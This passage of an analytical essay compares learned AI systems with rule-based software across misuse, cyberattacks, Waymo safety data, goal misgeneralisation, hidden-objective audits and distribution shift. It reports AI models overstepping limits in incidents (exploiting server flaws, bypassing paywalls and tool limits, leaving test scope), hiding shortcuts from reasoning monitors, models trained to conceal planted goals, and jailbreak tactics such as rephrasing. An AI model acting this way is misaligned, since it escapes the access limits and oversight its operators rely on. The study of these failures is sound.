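One view of AI risk is that the main near-term danger comes from people who use software to hurt others. On this view, a learned system is dangerous because it competently does what a fraudster or an attacker asks. A second argument is that a learned system that sometimes makes mistakes may still be safer than the tired or careless person it replaces.

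### Harm on request

*Misuse* means deliberately using a system to cause harm. It doesn't require the system to have an opaque objective. Someone running a scam wants a language model that follows instructions faithfully, and a hidden goal would get in the way. The danger would grow with the system's capabilities even if engineers understood what every weight does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as lost jobs. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had made such images of them. Voice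 cloning can help phone scammers impersonate relatives, and in another study listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time.

More capable AI does not always lead to proportionally more harm. In experiments, AI-generated text persuades people at least as well as text written by non-experts. Yet only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, perhaps because getting a message in front of people costs more than writing it. The risk is harder to judge in biology. One recent model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a weapon. The novice would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much protection that gives.

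Bengio and colleagues describe malfunctions in which AI systems invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice, still too often for many high-stakes uses. They judged that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control. They do not rank misuse above malfunction, and they say that nobody has good statistics on how common AI-generated fakes are or how much harm they do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further and lists misuse and crime among the risks that are "already more pronounced" in actual incidents. Both works are about the most advanced AI, so neither shows whether criminals do more harm with learned systems than with ordinary software.

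### The attacks of autumn 2026

The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* stops before December 2025. By then, one developer had reported an intrusion in which its models did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. AI agents tended to lose track of long operations and get stuck on simple errors. In late September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that there was still no comparable rise in attacks.

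That changed within weeks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used automated tools that security teams had built to test their own defences. They combined these with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

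In the NCSC's less alarming assessment, the tools exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no ability that was otherwise unavailable. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau announced no arrests and identified no culprits. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the tools automate the work from surveying a network to stealing data, but people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI gave no count of incidents. Two agencies have reported more attacks, but there is no public figure for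 how many more or how much damage they did.

Automation could explain why attacks rose even if the weaknesses are old and the abilities ordinary, because it lowers the cost of each attempt. Suppose that breaking into a small firm is worth £2,000 to a criminal and that one attempt in 50 succeeds. Each attempt then brings in £40 on average. If an attempt takes £200 of a skilled person's time, the firm isn't worth attacking. If an automated tool cuts the cost to £5, the firm and others like it become targets, even though neither the weakness nor the prize has changed. The calculation also supports the NCSC's advice. If the firm fixes its obvious weaknesses and the chance of success falls to one in 1,000, an attempt brings in £2 on average, which is less than the £5 it costs.

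### NotPetya

People have also done enormous damage with software that used no machine learning. In June 2017, hackers tampered with an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, adding malware now known as NotPetya. It copied itself from machine to machine and scrambled their data. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data. Within hours it had crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, among many others, and it also reached companies in Russia. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and American prosecutors charged six of its intelligence officers in 2020. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

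The NotPetya malware followed instructions that people wrote. It had no learned behavior, and its programmers could have read every line of its code. They may still not have foreseen how far it would spread, since a fixed program that copies itself can reach systems its programmers never considered.

NotPetya adds a great deal to conventional software's *total contribution*, and the autumn's reports contain nothing comparable for learned systems. It is much less informative about the *difference the technique makes*. NotPetya took skilled, government-backed hackers, while the tools of 2026 seem to matter mainly because they let less skilled people run competent attacks and skilled people run more of them. So learning may have raised the number of attacks without, so far, raising the damage done by the worst one.

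A fair comparison would subtract the attacks that AI prevents. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues were unsure which side would gain more. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected attackers to gain more in the short term, because organisations cannot yet trust automated defences to act on their own.

### Refusal is learned too

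People who stress the dangers of learning can reasonably reply to the misuse argument that most commercial language models are supposed to refuse harmful requests, and that these refusals come largely from training. A bank's website rejects a wrong password because a programmer wrote a rule for it, whereas a language model refuses to help with fraud because training rewarded refusals on a collection of examples. Nobody can tell from the model's weights which other requests it will refuse.

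Bengio and colleagues found that getting harmful answers out of models had become harder, but that users could still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. An unusual phrasing is an out-of-distribution input. The failure is worrying because the model still answers as skilfully as ever when its restraint fails to carry over to that input, which is the same structure as goal misgeneralisation.

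Misuse also makes rare failures matter more. Suppose a model refuses 999 out of every 1,000 phrasings of a harmful request. A tester who tried phrasings at random would give it 99.9 per cent. An attacker who can try $k$ of them, each with an independent chance of success, gets through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{k}$$

which is about 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and developers can close the account long before the thousandth, but an accidental user would meet this fault once in a thousand requests while a determined one goes looking for it.

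Written rules can't easily replace trained refusals. A filter that blocks a list of words will miss paraphrases, an ordinary case of brittleness, and may also block a nurse who asks about overdoses. Developers therefore combine trained refusals with separate filters and account monitoring, hoping that one will catch requests that another misses.

The same skills can also do damage when nobody intends any. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real computer systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. The developers had wanted to measure hacking ability, and no criminal was involved. An attacker can also make someone else's AI assistant act on the attacker's behalf by hiding instructions in material the assistant will read. Such an attack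 involves both misuse by a person and a failure of a learned system, so counting it as only one of them would be arbitrary.

Better training would not stop all misuse. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Removing them doesn't require a flaw in how the model learned to refuse. A security team testing its own network may also make exactly the same request as an intruder, so even a perfectly trained model could not always tell from the words whether to help.

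In those cases the remedy has to be controlling who gets access, and that control is hard to restore once lost. ThreatRoundup reports that one of the attack tools disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count of its control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, and 7,596 of them first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers, but removing the tool did not stop people from using it.

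### The driver a machine replaces

The argument from human error compares a learned system with the person who would otherwise do the job. The person replaces the rule in the formula for $\Delta$, and a negative result means that switching to the machine prevents harm, even if its remaining mistakes look strange. The best evidence comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

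*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and uses police reports and state mileage figures to estimate how often human drivers in the same areas had crashes of each type. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the reductions relative to human drivers as 85 per cent for suspected serious injuries, 96 per cent for crashes at intersections, 92 per cent for those involving pedestrians, and 82 per cent for those involving cyclists or motorcyclists.

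Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website, which now covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
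| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives. The intervals follow from the counts, assuming that crashes happen independently and that the human figures are exactly right. Chance alone can't explain reductions this large, so any serious doubt must be about the human figures.

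The 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes includes a correction for crashes that people don't report. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes, so it multiplies the human crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts the human rate up or down according to which parts of each city its cars use.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so it helps that the insurers' institute IIHS did its own analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage. The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash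 less often than people* (2026). By the same method as in the table, the 95 per cent interval for that reduction is roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so both could be right, but any single figure for how much safer the cars are should come with a description of the crashes it covers.

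Driverless cars often travel empty, which makes a crash less likely to injure someone. Using reports from all American operators, Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 28 per cent of crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent for cars with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised their share to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This affects the harm per crash, not the number of crashes. Waymo points out that crashes in which any vehicle's airbags went off also fell by 82 per cent, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

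Jang found that driverless cars rarely hit the car in front in rear-end crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. This counts against the suspicion that cautious driverless cars merely pass their crashes on to the cars behind them by braking abruptly.

Other limits matter more for judging the safety of learning in general. The comparisons cover ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow. They leave out freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo has also driven too few miles so far to compare death rates. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the distance Waymo has covered. The human crash rate also includes drunk and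 drowsy drivers, and there is no separate rate for sober, attentive ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Cheap automated driving might also increase the amount of driving, which is the effect of learning on $N$. A Waymo mile carries about 18 per cent of the injury-crash risk of an average human-driven mile, so the service reduces such crashes if more than 18 per cent of its miles, including the empty ones, replace miles that a person would have driven. That seems very likely for a taxi service. Waymo uses a different test, arguing that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased. That test is wrong because if nearly all the passengers would otherwise have taken the train, the service would add injury crashes even if total traffic barely rose.

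The argument from human error is convincing for city streets in good weather. It doesn't settle whether learning is riskier than rules, because it compares learned driving software with human drivers, and software written mostly as rules might do better or worse than the learned kind. A good average record so far is also limited evidence about a hidden fault that a whole fleet shares but that appears only in a rare situation.

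The argument is also strongest where the machine takes over completely, but in many cars now on sale, the system steers and brakes while a person is supposed to watch and step in. IIHS warns that this monotonous monitoring tires people out and that many trust the technology too much. Bengio and colleagues describe the same tendency, *automation bias*, in people who accept an AI system's answers without enough scrutiny. If such a car fails to detect a stationary lorry while the driver is looking at a phone, an investigator could record the crash as human error, even though the driver may have stopped watching because the system had handled every previous lorry.

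## Can anyone tell what a system is aiming at?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical network that sought red things instead of doors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the same kind of fault in real networks. Those networks were tiny by current standards, but the experiments are still the clearest demonstration of how little one can learn about a system's goal by watching it succeed.

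### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates new levels endlessly, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network agent to play from the pixels on the screen. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there.

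The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Coins often lie on the way to the end, so an agent that ignores them still runs into many of them. The paper suggests that the small advantage came from getting killed or stuck less often.

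Nobody could have discovered this from the training score. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin, and $E$ the hypothesis that it seeks the end of the level. Someone who watches a run $\tau$ should update the odds by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(E \mid \tau)}{P(C \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid E)}{P(\tau \mid C)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(C)}$$

In a training level both goals send the agent to the same spot, so the middle fraction is about 1, and the observer learns nothing about which goal the agent has, even after a million levels. If the coin is moved, an agent seeking it might miss it 2 per cent of the time, and an agent seeking the end 45 per cent of the time. A single miss would then multiply the odds in favour of $E$ by 22.5. Langosco and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning, which also considers whether the agent is seeking any goal at all.

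Training has the same difficulty, since both goals earn 10 points. In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. With the invented miss rates above, an agent that seeks the coin in this mixture earns an extra 10 × 0.02 × 0.43 points per level, or about 0.09. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere if the coins were spread over the last fifth of the level.

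But someone has to know what to vary. These researchers knew because they had removed the variety themselves, whereas an engineer who has never thought about brake lights will not look for scenes with unlit lorries. Some tasks also need much more variety than CoinRun did. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept using location as a guide until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large part of the maze.

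Even moving the coin did not establish exactly what the agent was aiming at. It could have been trying to go right or to reach a tall wall, and the researchers needed further experiments to find evidence favouring the first. The part of the network that chose the moves had also learned a different proxy from the part that estimated future reward, so a system like that may not have a single goal. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether they had meant "yellow" or "line", and the reward was consistent with both.

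### Hunting for a planted goal

An auditor doesn't know which questions would reveal a wrong goal in a language model, because the model responds to almost any text and the goal might affect its answers only on a subject nobody thinks to raise. The best-known attempt to find such a goal is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One group gave a model a secret objective, and other groups who knew nothing about it tried to identify it.

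The secret concerned *reward models*, which are programs that predict how highly people would rate a chatbot's reply. Developers use these predicted ratings to train chatbots, but the ratings contain errors that a chatbot can exploit. The researchers invented 52 such errors, for example that reward models give recipes higher ratings if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained the language model on documents that described these errors as established facts, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. That is good evidence that it had acquired something like a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when questioned.

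Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only send the model messages, much as a customer would, and did not find it.

One of the winners' tools was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers can try to name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it. Teams also searched the training data, where they found the invented documents about reward models that revealed the model's aim. The paper also introduced the technique of having the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to hide its aim when writing as the assistant, but this training did not fully carry over to other roles.

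Three wins and a loss are weak evidence about the value of access, since the teams also had different members. The documents also made the search easier than it would be in real life. If ordinary training accidentally gives a model a wrong goal, no document in the training data will explain that goal.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) dealt with the small numbers by building 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour using either examples of it or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method. An automated auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The auditor succeeded if any guess was right.

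| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Another model to write passages for the target to continue, outside any chat format | 58.0% |
| Another model to help draw out what the target would write as the user | 53.2% |
| Another model to supply the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that a separate testing program had with the target | 30.9% |
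| A tool that pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools here don't examine a network's internals, which slightly weakens the case for reading networks. Tools that did examine the internals helped with some of the easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent among models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference among models trained on examples. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal accurate clues and still not help, because the auditor seldom used it, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess.

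Most of the best prompting tool's success also came from the models trained on documents, where its success rate reached as much as 86.6 per cent. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and then received the more effective training against confessing. These models are probably the more realistic targets, since ordinary training rewards behaviour and does not usually describe the resulting goal in writing.

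What should a developer conclude from an audit that finds nothing? Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour of this sort, and that the auditor detects 58 per cent of them and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model with a clean audit has one anyway is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

So the audit has roughly halved the risk, which is useful but far less reliable than reading a written objective directly. Assuming no false alarms is also optimistic. Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model that has nothing to find. Much stronger auditors than Haiku 4.5 are now available, but developers also have much stronger models to audit.

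### Reasoning in plain English

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it without knowing anything about the weights. But the reasoning is itself an output of the network, and training shapes it like any other output, so researchers have to check whether it matches what actually leads to the answer.

Google accidentally found a failure of this kind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that training was teaching the model not to take shortcuts.

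A model can escape a penalty like that by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text, just as an agent in CoinRun could earn the same reward by seeking the coin or by running to the right. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In January, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already urged developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, and warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that they could easily lose the ability to monitor it.

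Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models are doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2026.

### What developers learned from incidents

Planted goals and penalised reasoning are experiments, or accidents that resemble them. Anthropic has also had to work out why its models did things that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, sorts a number of cases into four categories:

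- Claude exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company says the real-world impact was minimal and rates the behaviour as much less severe than four earlier break-ins, which it had examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Those break-ins happened during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

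A model that attacks a computer it mistakes for part of an exercise doesn't necessarily have a bad goal. That explanation is harder to apply to tests by AISI, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Its testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this rate doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

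None of this requires a secret plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes earlier incidents to motivated reasoning and to pursuing a narrow task to the point of harm. The goals "finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" produce the same behaviour until a rule, such as a paywall, gets in the way, so this could well be the same problem as in the coin-and-wall example. The diagnosis is plausible, but Anthropic reached it by looking at what the models had already done, and the same records would fit several other descriptions of the goal, some more worrying than others.

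Even finding the relevant transcripts took some effort. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three break-ins. In August it realised it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then ran a much wider search over about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe. Searching on that scale is a good way to find out what models have done, though here a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models.

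Anthropic's general case that its models are safe has to combine many clues of this sort. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that an undiscovered, severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. The argument relies on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, knowledge of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. The report admits that Anthropic may have underestimated how often models recognise a test, which matters because they may behave differently when they do.

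*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight. METR saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

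If models pose little risk because they can't do enough damage, their low risk is not evidence of what they aim at. This kind of safety also weakens with each more capable model, so the risk rises unless other kinds of safety improve.

### XCON and the limits of reading rules

Written rules are supposed to let people read a system's aims instead of inferring them. The best-documented test of that idea at scale is XCON, an expert system that the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation started using in 1980. Digital sold computers as collections of parts, and someone had to check that each order was complete and decide where every part went. XCON, originally called R1, took over that job. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it. He is a different person from the McDermott who wanted to rename STATE-OF-MIND.

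A typical XCON rule is roughly this: if the current step is assigning devices to controllers, a disk drive has no controller, and a suitable controller is free, then the system connects the drive to that controller. Anyone who knows the hardware can understand the rule. The purpose of the whole system was also always clear, which was to produce orders that worked when the customer plugged them in.

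It was hard to predict what the rules would do together. XCON kept a list of facts about the order. On each cycle, it found all the rules whose conditions matched the facts, chose one, and carried it out, which changed the facts for the next cycle. If several rules matched, it favoured those that used recent facts or had more specific conditions. Suppose that rule A puts any unplaced disk drive in the first cabinet. A colleague then adds rule B, which puts an unplaced drive in the second cabinet if the first contains a tape unit. B is more specific, so XCON chooses it whenever both apply. Nobody has edited A, and it still appears to cover every unplaced drive, but XCON no longer uses it when the first cabinet contains a tape unit.

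XCON grew from fewer than 800 rules in 1980 to about 3,300 by late 1983, according to *R1 Revisited* (1984), by Judith Bachant and John McDermott. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, put the number at 6,200 and estimated that about half of the rules changed every year, largely because Digital kept changing its products.

At one minute per rule, a person could read all 6,200 of XCON's rules in about 13 working days. But 3,100 changes a year is about 12 per working day, so around 160 rules would have changed before the reader finished. The rules also formed over 19 million pairs, any of which might have competed in the way A and B do. Most pairs would never compete, but a maintainer had to know which ones might.

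Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. Digital's own staff took part in the study, and the company had little to gain from exaggerating the trouble, except perhaps to justify the remedy, which was to rewrite XCON in a new language, RIME. In RIME, developers had to state what job a rule performed, such as proposing a next step or ruling one out. Jacob and Froscher (1990), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a related method in *A Software Engineering Methodology for Rule-Based Systems*. Programmers would divide rules into groups and declare which facts pass between them, so that a maintainer could change one group without studying all the others. Both methods add structure that if-then rules don't provide by themselves. Writing a system as rules is only a start, and people must also put a lot of work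 into keeping a large rule set readable.

Digital evidently thought the work worthwhile. Barker and O'Connor report in *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* that by 1989 the company's configuration programs together had about 17,500 rules, and that the company estimated they earned it more than $40 million a year.

Reading a rule also doesn't always reveal its purpose. William Clancey (1983), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, examined MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. One of its rules excluded tetracycline for children under eight because the drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule didn't state this reason. A doctor whose young patient might die without tetracycline would accept stained teeth, but nobody can tell from the rule that only teeth are at stake. The rule shows clearly that the system will always exclude the drug for these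 children, but its purpose existed only in the minds and notes of the people who wrote it.

### What access is worth

XCON's rules were tangled, but its maintainers were in a much better position than Anthropic's investigators to tell what their system was aiming at. If an order came out missing a cable, an engineer could fully explain the error by listing the rules that had fired and finding the one responsible, and could then correct that rule. The engineer would not have to wonder whether XCON was really aimed at pleasing a reward model, because it could have that aim only if somebody had written it in.

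Programmers sometimes write hidden behaviour into a system deliberately. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and controlled pollution properly only during them. Anyone with the code and enough time could have found those instructions, but regulators didn't have the code or a reason to suspect the software. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. Like moving the coin, this showed how the system behaved when conditions changed.

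Learned objectives are more opaque than written ones in one important way. Given enough time, someone with full access to a written system can rule out a hidden goal by reading it. For a one-line braking rule or a benefits formula, this takes minutes. Nobody can yet do that with a large network, where reading mostly helps people decide which experiments to run. A suspicious feature or a strange document in the training data can suggest what to test, but it takes an experiment to show what the model does.

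Both kinds of reading depend on access that most users don't have. A hospital or bank that rents a commercial language model can usually only send it messages and read the replies, which is the same access the losing team had in the 2025 audit.

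## Which kind fails worse in unfamiliar conditions?

Audits and track tests show how a system behaved in the conditions tested. Whether it will behave the same way elsewhere depends on what has changed. The term "distribution shift" covers several kinds of change, which degrade performance in different ways.

### What can change

Let $x$ be the input a system receives and $y$ the right answer. Statisticians describe a set of conditions by the probability of each combination of the two, which they can split in two ways:

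$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the relationship $P(y\mid x)$ between an input and its right answer stays the same. For example, an automatic braking system trained on images taken in sunshine might be used in fog. The images look different, but the system should still brake for a lorry in the road.

In *concept shift*, the link between inputs and correct outputs changes. If a parliament raises an income limit, some claims that used to be rightly refused should now be paid. A hand-written eligibility test and a network trained on old decisions will both keep refusing them. Someone can edit the test in minutes, but the network needs new training examples.

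In *label shift*, the proportions of different kinds of case change, but each kind looks the same as before. Suppose a fraud screen flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 1 per cent of honest ones. If one claim in ten is fraudulent, about 91 per cent of the flagged claims are fraud. If only one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the figure drops to about 8 per cent. The arithmetic is the same whether the screen uses a rule or a neural network.

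The kind of shift also depends on what the system can measure. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from a stationary lorry, needs about 12 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 98 on ice, so it should already be braking if the road is icy. The one-line brake receives only distance and speed, which are the same on both surfaces, so ice is a concept shift for it and more data would not help. A network with a camera may receive a visibly different image, in which case ice is a covariate shift and training on icy scenes can help.

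### How much worse the errors can get

There is a theorem about how far errors can grow. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a family of *classifiers*, meaning procedures that sort inputs into two classes, such as "brake" and "don't brake". For any classifier $h$ in the family,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

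Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of cases that $h$ gets wrong in the old or new conditions. The *divergence* $d$ measures how different the two sets of conditions are, but it counts only differences that matter to the family:

$$d = 2\max_{h,\,h'}\big|\,P_{\text{old}}(h \ne h') - P_{\text{new}}(h \ne h')\,\big|$$

We measure the difference between the old and new conditions by comparing how often two classifiers from the family disagree in each, and taking the largest change over all pairs (strictly, the supremum). The *joint error* $\lambda$ is the old error plus the new error of $h^*$, the classifier in the family with the lowest combined error.

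The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The new error of $h$ is at most the new error of $h^*$ plus the share of new cases on which the two disagree. That share is at most $d/2$ more than the share of old cases on which they disagree. Their old disagreement is at most the sum of their old errors.

An example with invented figures applies it to two learned brakes from the same family, one that responds to red lights and one that responds to obstacles. In the city where engineers collected the training scenes, the two brakes disagree on 1 per cent of scenes. On country roads, which have more fallen trees and unlit farm machines, they disagree on 21 per cent. The example assumes that no other pair's disagreement changes more, and that the obstacle brake is the best classifier across both places.

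| | Red-light brake | Obstacle brake |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the city | 1% | 0.5% |
| Half the divergence | 20% | 20% |
| Joint error | 2% | 2% |
| Bound on the error in the country | 23% | 22.5% |
| Actual error in the country | 21% | 1.5% |

The bounds are nearly equal because the divergence term has to cover the whole family, including its worst members. A high bound therefore means that a good score in the city can't rule out failure, which is the problem the CoinRun experiments demonstrated. The bound isn't evidence that a given network will fail.

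The theorem holds for every classifier in the family, however it was chosen, so it also applies to hand-written rules. One-line brakes that differ only in their threshold form such a family. Two of them respond differently only when the time to collision lies between their thresholds. If times to collision are distributed similarly on icy and dry roads, the divergence is close to zero. But at 50 km/h, the car has to start braking 0.9 seconds from a stationary obstacle on dry asphalt and 7.1 seconds from it on ice. A threshold that is safe on ice would make the car brake constantly on a dry road. No single threshold works well in both conditions, so the joint error is large.

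In theory, the two kinds of system differ most clearly in why they fail in unfamiliar conditions. A small family of readable rules may contain none that work there, while a large family of networks very likely contains one that works, but training may have picked a different one.

Engineers can estimate a simpler form of the divergence without knowing any right answers. They train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it mistakes a share $e_{\text{old}}$ of the old inputs for new, and a share $e_{\text{new}}$ of the new ones for old, the estimate is

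$$\hat d = 2\,(1 - e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}})$$

A classifier that can only guess is wrong half the time on each, which gives a score of 0, while a perfect classifier gives 2. An engineer could run this check on the inputs to a rule or a network for warning that conditions have changed.

As a guarantee for deep networks, the bound is nearly useless. Estimating the divergence from $m$ old and $m$ new inputs adds a further term,

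$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

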